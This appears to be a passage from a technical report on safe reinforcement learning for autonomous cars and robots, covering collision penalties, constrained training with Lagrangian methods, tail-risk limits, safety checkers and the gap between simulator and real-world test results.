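One solution is to make the car try a wider range of actions, so that it reaches the goal by accident often enough to learn from it. Another is to remove the car from the scene when it crashes, without a penalty. The car then loses only the chance to reach the goal, and its estimates can't become too pessimistic. But this approach fails the parked-car test, because crashing and parking both score 0, so any chance of arriving, however slim, makes setting off better than staying parked.

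### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues suggest a way to avoid choosing between a penalty so small that the car drives recklessly and one so large that it learns not to move. The designers first set the true penalty, based on the risk that people would accept in the real world. Training starts with a much smaller penalty and raises it in stages as the car improves, until it reaches the true value. The smaller early penalty is a form of shaping, but it leaves the final formula as the designers intended.

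Under the break-even rule, the penalty can rise as the car crashes less often. If each trip earns 100 points, a car that crashes once every two trips' worth of driving still gains points by moving as long as the penalty is below 200. Once it crashes only every 1,000 trips, the penalty can be nearly 100,000. Raising the penalty faster than the car improves makes it stop moving again, while raising it too slowly only wastes computer time.

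Knox and colleagues offered this as a proposal and called for experiments to show that it works. The learned penalty in ROSARL also starts near zero and grows, but its final value comes from the agent's own estimates rather than from a judgement about acceptable risk.

If cars behave like Brown and Young's maze agents, a car that was penalized only lightly for collisions early in training may keep some habits from that time. The designers should therefore check how the finished policy behaves in dangerous scenes.

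Knox and colleagues also mention starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. A car with such a policy reaches its destination often enough to make moving worthwhile even under a much larger penalty, so there is less need for a lenient stage.

### Money as a common unit

Designers still need a way to set the true penalty. An injury, a late arrival and a litre of fuel have no natural common unit, which is one reason designers resort to trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money so that the designer can add them up. The score for a drive would be the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects, including pedestrians.

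Governments do something like this when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which is estimated from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this $11.6 million figure for 2020.

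Suppose a 1.5-kilometre taxi ride is worth $10 to the passenger, and 100 of CaRL's points stand for that $10. Each point is then worth 10 cents, and so is CaRL's one-point deduction for a collision. If a death is valued at $11.6 million, the deduction for it should be 116 million points.

Even this price is surprisingly lenient. The $10 ride breaks even at one death per 1.16 million rides, or one per 1.74 million kilometres. Driving would still score higher than parking if the car killed someone almost half as often as US drivers have a police-reported crash of any kind.

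Yet with the same price on a life, the car should drive very carefully once it is moving. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, slowing down enough to arrive 10 seconds later costs less than 6 cents. The car should slow down whenever doing so reduces the chance of killing someone by more than about one in 200 million. The indifference point is lenient because rides are valuable, not because the price of a life is too low. This is a good reason to use the parked-car test to catch gross errors and to set the penalty another way.

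Putting a price on deaths also has serious problems. The $11.6 million figure is based on what people pay to reduce small risks, and hardly anyone would accept that sum in exchange for certain death. Using it to choose a general driving speed makes some sense, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether to hit a particular person the car can see.

The people who gain are also often not the ones at risk. When the department values a safer road, many of the people who pay for it also use it. But a hurrying taxi saves its passenger time by endangering pedestrians who were not consulted. Taken literally, the formula would let a passenger who valued catching a flight at $100,000 impose a nearly one-in-100 chance of death on someone else.

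Willingness to pay also depends on income. If designers used local figures, cars would drive less carefully in poor districts, where people can't afford to pay as much for safety. A single national figure avoids that, but it doesn't measure what people on a given street would pay.

Some outcomes are hard to put a number on. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law, which can lead to fines, days in court and even prison, as well as costs to the police and the courts. They also doubt that adding up separate values for each outcome is always right. If a drive counts as a success only when the car arrives and hits nobody, no amount of comfort or punctuality should make up for a collision, but when the values are added together, a large enough amount always will.

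## Penalties, constraints and absolute prohibitions

Under a finite *penalty*, a policy will cause harm whenever the gain is large enough. Designers who find that unacceptable can instead set a *limit*, a stated amount of harm that the policy must not exceed whatever the gain, or a *prohibition*, under which no gain justifies the harm. For the delivery robot, a penalty might be 5 points for each time it passes dangerously close to someone. A limit might be one close pass in every five trips, and a prohibition would rule out close passes altogether.

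### The constrained decision problem

To set a limit, the designer keeps two scores. The reward measures how well the task is going, and a separate *cost* counts harm or danger. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the standard definition, known as a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost over a run, and d is the limit on that cost. A policy whose expected cost exceeds d is ruled out, however high its return. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit.

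The robot's courtyard route scores 6 and its street route scores 4. Suppose the robot averages 0.5 close passes per trip in the courtyard and 0.1 on the street, and the limit is an average of 0.2. Always taking the courtyard breaks the limit. But a policy may choose at random, and one that takes the courtyard on a quarter of trips averages 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 close passes. Its average score is 4.5, the highest of any mix of the two routes that stays within the limit.

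This is an odd way to protect people, because it only limits how often the robot takes the dangerous route. Anyone in the courtyard on the fourth trip is in as much danger as before.

No fixed penalty makes this policy the only best one. If each close pass costs λ points, the courtyard scores 6 − 0.5λ and the street 4 − 0.1λ. The robot should always take the courtyard if λ is below 5 and always take the street if λ is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise give a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy.

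### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which adjusts the penalty weight λ as training goes on:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if that is negative, and repeat.

The number η sets how fast the weight moves. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack.

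Suppose η is 6, λ starts at 0, and each round of training finds the best route for the current weight. The robot first takes the courtyard, which exceeds the limit by 0.3, so λ rises by 1.8 each round, to 1.8, 3.6 and then 5.4. At that weight the street is better. It is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.6 to 4.8, and the robot returns to the courtyard. From then on it alternates between one round in the courtyard and three on the street.

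The average over the cycle is 0.2 close passes per trip, exactly the limit, but no single policy in the cycle is the right one. A company that stopped training at the wrong moment would release a robot that always crosses the courtyard and has two and a half times as many close passes as the limit allows. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, criticise earlier guarantees for this reason. If a guarantee covers only the average over all the policies produced in training, some policies can violate the limit as long as others stay far enough below it.

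Real networks change more gradually than this robot, but they also swing back and forth. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this to a lag in the weight, which is still small when the policy first becomes dangerous and still large after the policy has recovered. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the policy is over the limit. To avoid overshooting, the correction is gentler where a small change to the network would change the cost a lot. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the weight, λ, as part of the machine's state and keep updating it in use. With their method, the delivery robot would cross the courtyard on one trip in four by design.

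### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. Their main example minimises cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, with *x* between 0° and 90°. We can read *x* as how boldly a machine drives, cos *x* as the time it loses and sin *x* as the danger it causes. If the limit on danger is 0.5, the solution is *x* = 30°.

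A fixed penalty replaces the limit with a weight *c*, and the machine minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. The table shows this total for two values of *c*.

| Boldness | Time lost | Danger | Total, *c* = 0.8 | Total, *c* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.47 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

With the smaller weight the machine drives as dangerously as it can, and with the larger one it takes no risk. The total bulges upwards between the two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end, and no weight gives 30°. The Lagrangian method found the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested, although they had to damp the changes in the weight because the plain version doesn't converge on this problem.

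The example is less decisive for reinforcement learning, because a policy can randomise. A machine that chooses 0° and 90° equally often has an average danger of 0.5, which meets the limit, and loses only 0.5 in time, compared with 0.87 at 30°. If the limit applies to the average, the best policy therefore switches between perfect caution and maximum danger instead of choosing 30°.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that tuning a penalty weight takes a lot of computation, since each guess requires a full training run. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as the step size η in the Lagrangian method, 15 came that close. The Lagrangian classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for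 the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

Their last argument, about accountability, seems to me the strongest where people can get hurt. A regulator can check whether a system meets a limit of one serious collision per million kilometres, and anyone who relaxes that limit has to change the stated number. A collision weight of 0.75 doesn't commit the designer to any specific result, and lowering it to 0.5 looks like routine tuning.

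### The case for a single reward

Nangue Tasse and colleagues take the opposite view. They appeal to the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to write as a reward function, so adding one gives the designer two difficult jobs. They also object that researchers typically set the limit so high that the machine still causes harm unacceptably often. Their alternative is a single reward that includes the Minmax penalty.

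That works if the aim is the lowest achievable chance of harm. It doesn't work for an agreed level above zero, as the delivery robot shows, unless the designer changes what the reward can depend on. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the running total of the constrained quantity to the machine's state and penalises runs whose total exceeds the limit, so a single reward can replace a separate constraint.

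Wolf and colleagues keep the ordinary state but penalise the square of the amount by which the policy's average exceeds the limit, so a policy within the limit incurs no penalty. Their method is for exploration, which aims to visit as wide a range of situations as possible rather than to earn a task reward. They prove that, for this aim, the final policy comes close to the best possible result and to meeting the limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this type from their criticism, because the limit is still part of the formula. The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A designer can use a reward or a constraint, as long as the agreed limit appears in the training problem.

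### Experiments with constrained training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a standard way to compare constrained methods. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained learning as the standard way to study how machines can explore safely. According to Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning*, early results showed that ordinary training could teach a four-legged robot called Doggo to move around. Constrained training worked for simpler robots but struggled to teach Doggo to walk safely.

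Belouadah and colleagues ran CSPO and 11 other methods on nine tasks from a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 points per run. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine. A standard Lagrangian method exceeded it on four, usually by a point or two but once by more than five. EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, exceeded it once, by 0.2, though it often earned less reward. On a task with a running robot, at least three other methods stayed within the limit and earned over a third more reward than CSPO.

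Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *SafeVLA*. They trained a household robot that receives camera images and written instructions, in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and knives near the edge of a table. Each violation, such as a collision or touching a hot stove, counted as 1 point. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, then the average number of points per run.

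| Task | No safety term | Cost subtracted from reward | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

The constrained robot did better on both measures in all three tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights, none that met the limit matched its success rate. In tasks designed to be impossible, the constrained robot averaged 2.2 violations per run, compared with 72 for the robot with no safety term.

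Both the constraint and the training homes contributed to the result. When the researchers trained a robot with the same algorithm in one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost on the first task rose to 5.0, slightly worse than the result from subtracting the cost from the reward. A robot trained under a limit on harm can learn from it only about harms that occur in training.

The limit for the first task was about 2.3 violations per run, 20% of the level that the robot with no safety term had settled at. That robot behaved very badly, so a fifth of its violations may still be more than anyone would accept at home. Zhang and colleagues also tested their robot in homes with different colours, lighting or materials. They describe the effect of these changes as limited, and the robot was still much safer than the alternatives, but its average rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 violations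 per run, over the limit each time.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applied a stricter standard, counting a run as successful only if the robot completed the task with no violations. By that standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation runs and the paper's own method in 68%.

All these figures describe finished policies. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the final policy's return and cost, which leaves out harm done during training. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often policies break the limit during training, but only after the first 30%. Those violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal if a robot kept learning in someone's kitchen.

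### Rare disasters within an average limit

A limit on average harm treats many small harms the same as one large harm with the same total. Suppose two policies each have ten equally likely outcomes. One causes 2 units of harm in every outcome. The other causes 20 units in one outcome and none in the other nine. Both average 2 units, so both meet a limit of 2.

*Tail-risk measures* summarize the bad outcomes separately. The 90% *value at risk* is the smallest value that the cost does not exceed in at least 90% of runs. The 90% *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

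| Policy | Average | 90% value at risk | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 2 in all ten | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Erratic: 0 in nine, 20 in one | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The erratic policy looks perfectly safe under value at risk, because the disaster falls just outside the 90% of outcomes that the measure covers. CVaR includes the disaster, and a limit of 5 on CVaR would allow only the steady policy. The 2023 paper on state augmentation shows that its penalties can reproduce limits on either measure.

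CVaR helps much less with very rare harms. Suppose one car trip in a million injures someone and every other trip has no cost. The worst 1% of trips then includes the one injury and thousands of harmless trips, so its average cost is exactly 100 times the average over all trips. A CVaR limit of 100*d* would therefore allow the same policies as a limit of *d* on the average cost. For CVaR to add anything, the designer would have to apply it to the worst millionth of trips, and estimating that takes many millions of trips.

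### A limit above zero is a tolerance

A constraint does not reward a policy for causing less harm than the limit allows. If two policies within the limit earn the same return, they rank equally, even if one has 0.2 close passes per trip and the other has none. If more danger earns more reward, the best policy uses the whole allowance, as the delivery robot does. Designers can fix this by keeping a penalty alongside the limit, so that harm below the limit still lowers a policy's score.

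A limit on close passes also sets how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. The robot's penalty weight hovers around 5 points per close pass, the value at which the two routes tie. Each second of delay loses the robot 0.1 points, so a limit of 0.2 close passes implies that avoiding one is worth 50 seconds of delay. A designer who thinks 50 seconds is far too low should tighten the limit. Checking the final weight is an easy way to find the trade-off a limit implies.

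Setting the limit to zero removes the tolerance, but if even the most careful driving carries some risk, no policy that drives can satisfy the constraint. The weight then keeps rising, in effect towards an infinite penalty. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating this rise as a sign that the requirement may be impossible to meet.

### Infinite penalties and small probabilities

If hitting someone scores minus infinity, every action that carries some chance of it has the same expected return, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. The penalty seems to express the idea that no delivery is worth a child's life, yet it scores driving past a school at 20 km/h the same as driving past at 200 km/h, since either could hit a child. Even staying parked might score the same, since a cyclist could ride into the car.

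Philosophers have studied this problem for moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes a case from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. The case raises the question of how sure we must be that the skier is guilty if killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden.

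Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolute prohibition could treat acts that might break it. It could forbid any act with any chance of breaking it, which would rule out nearly everything. It could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could set a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

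A threshold permits small risks that add up. If each trip has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing someone, every trip is allowed, but a fleet that makes a million trips has a 59% chance of killing at least one person. Huemer argues that if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not we do the other, doing both should be acceptable too. A threshold violates this principle because two acts that each fall below it can exceed it together.

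The problem is worse for machines, because the designer has to decide what counts as one act. Suppose a car chooses an action ten times a second and each choice is allowed a risk of up to one in a million. Over an hour, the total risk could reach 3.5%.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined chance of convicting an innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If it includes everyone's acts, a jury must demand more proof because other juries have convicted people, and a taxi may have to stay off the road because other taxis drove yesterday.

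Another reply is to cap the risk to each person instead of the total. This suits driving quite well, since different trips mostly endanger different people. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people. A 10% cap per person forbids the shooting but allows the missile strike, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed. A cap per person therefore has to be combined with a limit on total harm.

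A third reply is to forbid only intentional harm, so that an accident on the road would not break the rule. Huemer answers that the uncertainty arises again whenever we don't know who the target is. A drone operator may intend to hit a missile site and still be only 95% sure that the target isn't a farm.

Huemer proposes giving up infinite weight. If harm that is certain to occur has a very large but finite weight W, harm with probability *p* has weight *p* × W. This rule is consistent and handles small risks sensibly, but it makes the prohibition a penalty again, which a large enough gain would outweigh.

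Absolute rules work when a machine can verify its own compliance. A car can't verify that it will never injure anyone, but it can verify that it hasn't commanded more than 30 km/h, and a drone can verify that it hasn't received an approval code. Huemer doubts that any widely held moral theory can avoid the problem of uncertainty by relying only on conditions we can be certain about. Engineers have more freedom because they can choose rules about commands and then work out separately how much harm those rules prevent.

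### Checkers outside the policy

An engineer can enforce such a rule with a *checker*, a separate program that examines each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that break the rule. The checker does this however large the reward for the action, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead, and the checker assumes a 0.2-second delay before braking and then a deceleration of 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car would travel 3 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, a total of 21.75 metres, so the checker blocks that speed. At 14 m/s, the car would stop in 19.1 metres, so the checker allows that speed.

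The check has to look ahead to catch irrecoverable situations before the car enters them. Tayal and Nambi use a method from control theory, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, to identify such situations. Leaving out discounting, it gives each state *s* the value

V(*s*) = max over policies of [min over future times of ℓ]

where ℓ is the safety margin, such as the distance to spare, and is negative once a violation occurs. For each possible policy, the formula takes the worst moment that lies ahead, and then it picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V is zero or more, the machine still has some way to stay safe. If V is negative, the situation is irrecoverable.

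If the machine starts in a safe state, and a checker that knows V exactly permits only actions that keep V at zero or above, the machine never breaks the rule, however badly its network was trained. This guarantee is much stronger than the one an average limit provides, but it depends on the checker's model being right. For example, if the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car that the checker allowed to approach at 14 m/s hits the pedestrian at about 7.6 m/s.

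Exact values of V are rarely available for a robot that works from camera images. Tayal and Nambi trained a network to estimate V from safety scores that another AI model gave each image. They used the estimate during training, not to check the robot's actions later. They trained the robot only on the task where the estimate indicated that it could stay safe, and only on safety elsewhere. In a simulated navigation task, the rate of safe success was 54%, compared with 33% when they used the same estimate as a Lagrangian penalty. Because the estimate can be wrong, they report test results and do not claim a guarantee. They also warn that the network needs to learn from enough near-violations, which are hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare.

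*VLSA* (2025) puts a safety layer outside the policy. The layer corrects a robot's actions as it works, without retraining the policy. It raised the collision avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9%. That is a big improvement, but the robot still failed to avoid a collision more than a fifth of the time, which most people would not call a safety guarantee.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a second check, so a candidate action must be predicted to be safe and also be compatible with finishing the task. Without something like it, a checker can keep a robot safe by leaving it stuck. In these tests, the simulator supplies the monitor with collisions and costs, which a real robot would have to detect for itself.

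The hardest thing to model is what other people will do. Suppose the checker assumes that anyone on the pavement might run into the road at any moment, and that a child near the kerb could be in front of the car within half a second. To stop in that time, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and good brakes, the car can't go faster than 1.8 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk. A designer who wants it to go faster has to assume that people on the pavement will usually stay there, but then the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out.

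## What success in a simulator does and does not show

A simulated test shows how a policy behaves under the simulator's assumptions. Applying the result to a real street requires separate evidence that those assumptions hold there. Similarly, a checker that assumes dry brakes will let a car approach a pedestrian too fast on a wet road, however carefully engineers programmed it.

Developers usually respond to the reality gap by making the simulator more accurate. *Fidelity* is a simulator's accuracy in some chosen respect, such as the look of the road or the grip of the tyres. *Predictive validity* is how well results in the simulator predict results in reality. A simulator can have high fidelity but very low predictive validity.

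Suppose a simulator shows the delivery robot's courtyard in photographic detail but lets the robot brake at 4 m/s², when the real paving allows only 2 m/s² after rain. At a speed of 2 m/s, the robot stops in half a metre in the simulator but needs a full metre in the real courtyard. If a passer-by steps out 0.8 metres ahead, the robot stops in time in the simulator but would hit her in reality. A simulator that showed the courtyard as plain grey blocks but used the correct braking rate would have predicted the collision.

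How much a discrepancy matters also depends on the situation. In the simulator, the car in the checker example is moving at 14 metres per second, brakes after a 0.2-second delay and stops in 19.1 metres. If the real delay is 0.3 seconds, it needs 20.5 metres. A pedestrian 25 metres away is safe in both cases, but one 20 metres away is safe only in the simulator.

### False confidence and false alarms

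Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead testers: *false confidence*, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm*, when a system fails in simulation but would have passed in reality. After a false alarm, engineers look for a defect that exists only in the simulator.

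Comparing overall pass rates can hide both errors. Suppose a team runs 100 paired trials, meaning that each situation happens once in the simulator and once on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 88 | 4 |
| **Fails in the simulator** | 4 | 4 |

The pass rate is 92% in both the simulator and the real tests, but the simulator missed four of the eight real failures, and half of the failures it produced were false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish all four numbers and to separate routine situations from those close to the pass mark, where a small difference can change the result.

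False confidence is also the more serious error, because it can put a dangerous car on the road, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's week. A team can reduce false confidence by requiring a safety margin, such as making the simulated car stop with two metres to spare. This catches more of the real failures but also produces more false alarms.

### Six places where a driving simulator can differ from reality

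Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The table gives illustrative examples, some from simulators described earlier in this report.

| Component | What it covers | A possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and the weather | The simulated lane markings are always fresh |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Simulated pedestrians never react to the car |
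| Perception | Sensors and what they detect | The policy receives exact positions as numbers |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of where it is | Real satellite positioning drifts by a metre |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the car's motion | The tyres grip too well, as in the early Tartu runs |
| Control unit | The computer and driving software | The car's own computer responds more slowly |

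The division is useful because many tests mix the two. Engineers can drive a real car on an empty track while software feeds it images of virtual pedestrians. This test uses real brakes and tyres but provides no evidence about how pedestrians behave. Likewise, a recording from a real camera can show whether the perception system finds a cyclist, but not whether the car then avoids her, because the recording stays the same whichever way the car steers.

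Testing the same policy in several simulators and finding that they agree adds little evidence about how it will perform in real use, because the simulators may share a mistaken assumption. Running one simulator a million times has a similar limit, since repetition reduces the effect of chance but does not correct modelling errors.

### What 235 studies measured

The six components come from an October 2026 survey in which Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the reality gap in driving, chosen from 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it. Nearly all reported some kind of evaluation, and 132 directly compared simulated results with matching real ones.

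The comparisons were mostly narrow. The survey groups the relevant measures into four families, and counts the studies that used each:

- 107 compared sensor data or perception, for example by checking whether a detector finds the same objects in simulated and real images.
- 96 compared the car's behaviour, such as its speed or path.
- 37 compared vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration.
- 34 compared safety outcomes, in most cases the rate of collisions.

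Only 61 studies used measures from more than one family, nine used three or more, and three used all four. A discrepancy affects a test result in steps. The simulated image differs from the real one, which changes what the car does, which turns a pass into a fail. Tracing those steps would normally take measures from at least two families, so at most about a quarter of the studies could have done it. Lambertenghi and colleagues couldn't determine from their data how many of the 61 did.

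They warn against treating a smaller discrepancy as proof that test verdicts now agree. A more realistic image may not change how the system drives. Other faults may also remain, such as unrealistic driver behaviour in a simulator that models its laser sensors very well. More than half of the studies used a reference for comparison that had no localisation, actuation or control unit, so they could not have found a problem in those parts.

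### BehaviorBench and the other drivers

Other road users are probably the hardest of the six components to copy, because they respond to the car. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, released in May 2026, to measure how much a policy's results depend on these road users. Its starting situations come from recordings of real traffic. One set has 1,000 scenes picked at random, and the other has the 1,000 most interactive scenes, ranked by a formula that includes how many other vehicles cross the car's path and how long the car spends within three seconds of a possible collision.

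In each scene, one car runs the policy under test, and a separate program controls the traffic. The test stops when the car reaches its goal, leaves the road or collides. A collision counts against the car only if it is at fault under the test's rules, so being hit from behind while driving normally does not count.

Policies trained by self-play get lower overall scores among unfamiliar traffic, as we have seen, and their collision rates show the problem more starkly. Distelzweig and colleagues list the share of scenes in which such a policy caused a collision:

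| Surrounding traffic | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The same type of self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| A hand-written rule for keeping distance | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A network trained to imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Recordings of human drivers | 21.2% | 9.5% |

The driving policy caused eight times as many collisions among cars following a simple rule as among cars running the same policy. In the interactive scenes, it caused a collision in 5.1% of runs among cautious drivers and 3.6% among aggressive ones, so aggressive traffic wasn't the main difficulty.

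Longer training didn't solve this. Distelzweig and colleagues tested policies at intervals during training, up to 100 billion steps. The collision rate stayed close to zero when a policy drove among copies of itself, but it was roughly ten times as high among the rule-following cars and didn't steadily improve. A developer who looked only at the self-play results would have seen almost no collisions.

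Traffic controlled by the self-play policy produced the best results but was the least like human traffic. On a standard realism score, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones, the recordings get 0.80, the imitation network 0.74, the hand-written rule 0.67 and the self-play policy 0.64.

Some of the collisions in the 21.2% figure are likely to be false alarms, because the recordings are of real drivers who can't react to the policy. The real rate is unknown, because BehaviorBench compares simulators with each other and includes no road tests. It also gives the policy exact positions for everything nearby, so it leaves out perception errors.

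Changing how the other cars drive can change which system looks better. In the random scenes, the hand-written planner PDM-Closed scored 64 points to the self-play policy's 58 when the other cars followed the rules, but only 55 to the policy's 58 when they drove aggressively. The roads and the planners were the same in both tests.

### How to measure agreement

Simulators for robot arms are easier to check against reality, because a failed attempt to pick up a banana hurts nobody and takes a minute to repeat. Researchers run several policies on the same tasks in the simulator and on the real robot, then compare the success rates. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures for this comparison.

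The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If policy *i* succeeds at a rate of Rᵢ in reality and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

A value of 1 means a perfect line and 0 means no linear relation.

The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. Each policy's score is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator places in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is no such policy. The metric is the average of these scores, so confusing a good policy with a bad one adds much more than confusing two that are nearly as good as each other.

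Here are four imaginary policies and three imaginary simulators:

| | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 92% |
| Policy B | 70% | 65% | 35% | 94% |
| Policy C | 40% | 35% | 20% | 95% |
| Policy D | 30% | 20% | 15% | 91% |
| Correlation | | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Ranking error | | 0.05 | 0 | 0.28 |

Simulator X ranks policies A and B in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10, the other two policies contribute nothing, and the average over all four is 0.05. The correlation is still 0.96. High correlations are easy to get when policies differ a great deal, but a developer more often has to choose between two close versions of the same policy, and X gets that kind of choice wrong.

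Simulator Y has perfect marks on both measures, yet it halves every success rate. Neither measure detects an error of that kind.

In simulator Z the tasks are so easy that every policy scores above 90%, and the small differences between scores are mostly noise. The simulator ranks C, which fails more than half the time in reality, above A and B. Jain and colleagues found a similar problem in Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, where nearly all the policies they tested scored between 90% and 95% even though their real performance ranged from good to poor.

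### Recent results with robot arms

The recent studies mostly test *vision-language-action* policies, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. One of the best results comes from *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), which built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and compared policies' scores there with results from RoboArena, a shared benchmark that uses real robots. The policies were not trained on the simulated scenes beforehand. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.96, based on 752 real tasks. The correlations were also positive for opening and closing things like drawers, but these figures are much less certain, with fewer real trials behind them.

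PolaRiS turns a user's video of a particular room, filmed in a few minutes, into a simulated copy realistic enough for a robot's cameras. Jain and colleagues copied six real set-ups and tested four policies in each, with 50 simulated runs and 20 real ones per policy. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any single set-up was 0.81.

Those figures depend on an extra training step. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably, even though the copied rooms looked very like the originals. Jain and colleagues combined the real robot's movements with simulated pictures and concluded that small visual differences a person would hardly notice, such as missing shadows between objects, caused most of the mismatch. They therefore trained each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated rooms, which got it used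 to simulated images without teaching it the test tasks. A few hundred training steps improved the agreement considerably, but too many made it worse again.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most direct study of what improves agreement between simulated and real results. It compares three existing simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. Its main measure is *rank correlation*, which considers only the order of the policies and averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators.

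A simulator can be a good guide to one question and useless for another, and an average score can hide the difference. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the simulator in the middle ranked the policies perfectly. When they changed the lighting or blurred the image, the correlation between its ranking and the real-world ranking was zero.

On the real robots, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most, followed by a changed layout, and altered images hardly mattered. Of the three simulators, only the best reproduced this pattern. In the second-best, a changed layout reduced success the most. This suggests that when choosing a simulator, it is useful to check what makes policies fail in it as well as how often they fail.

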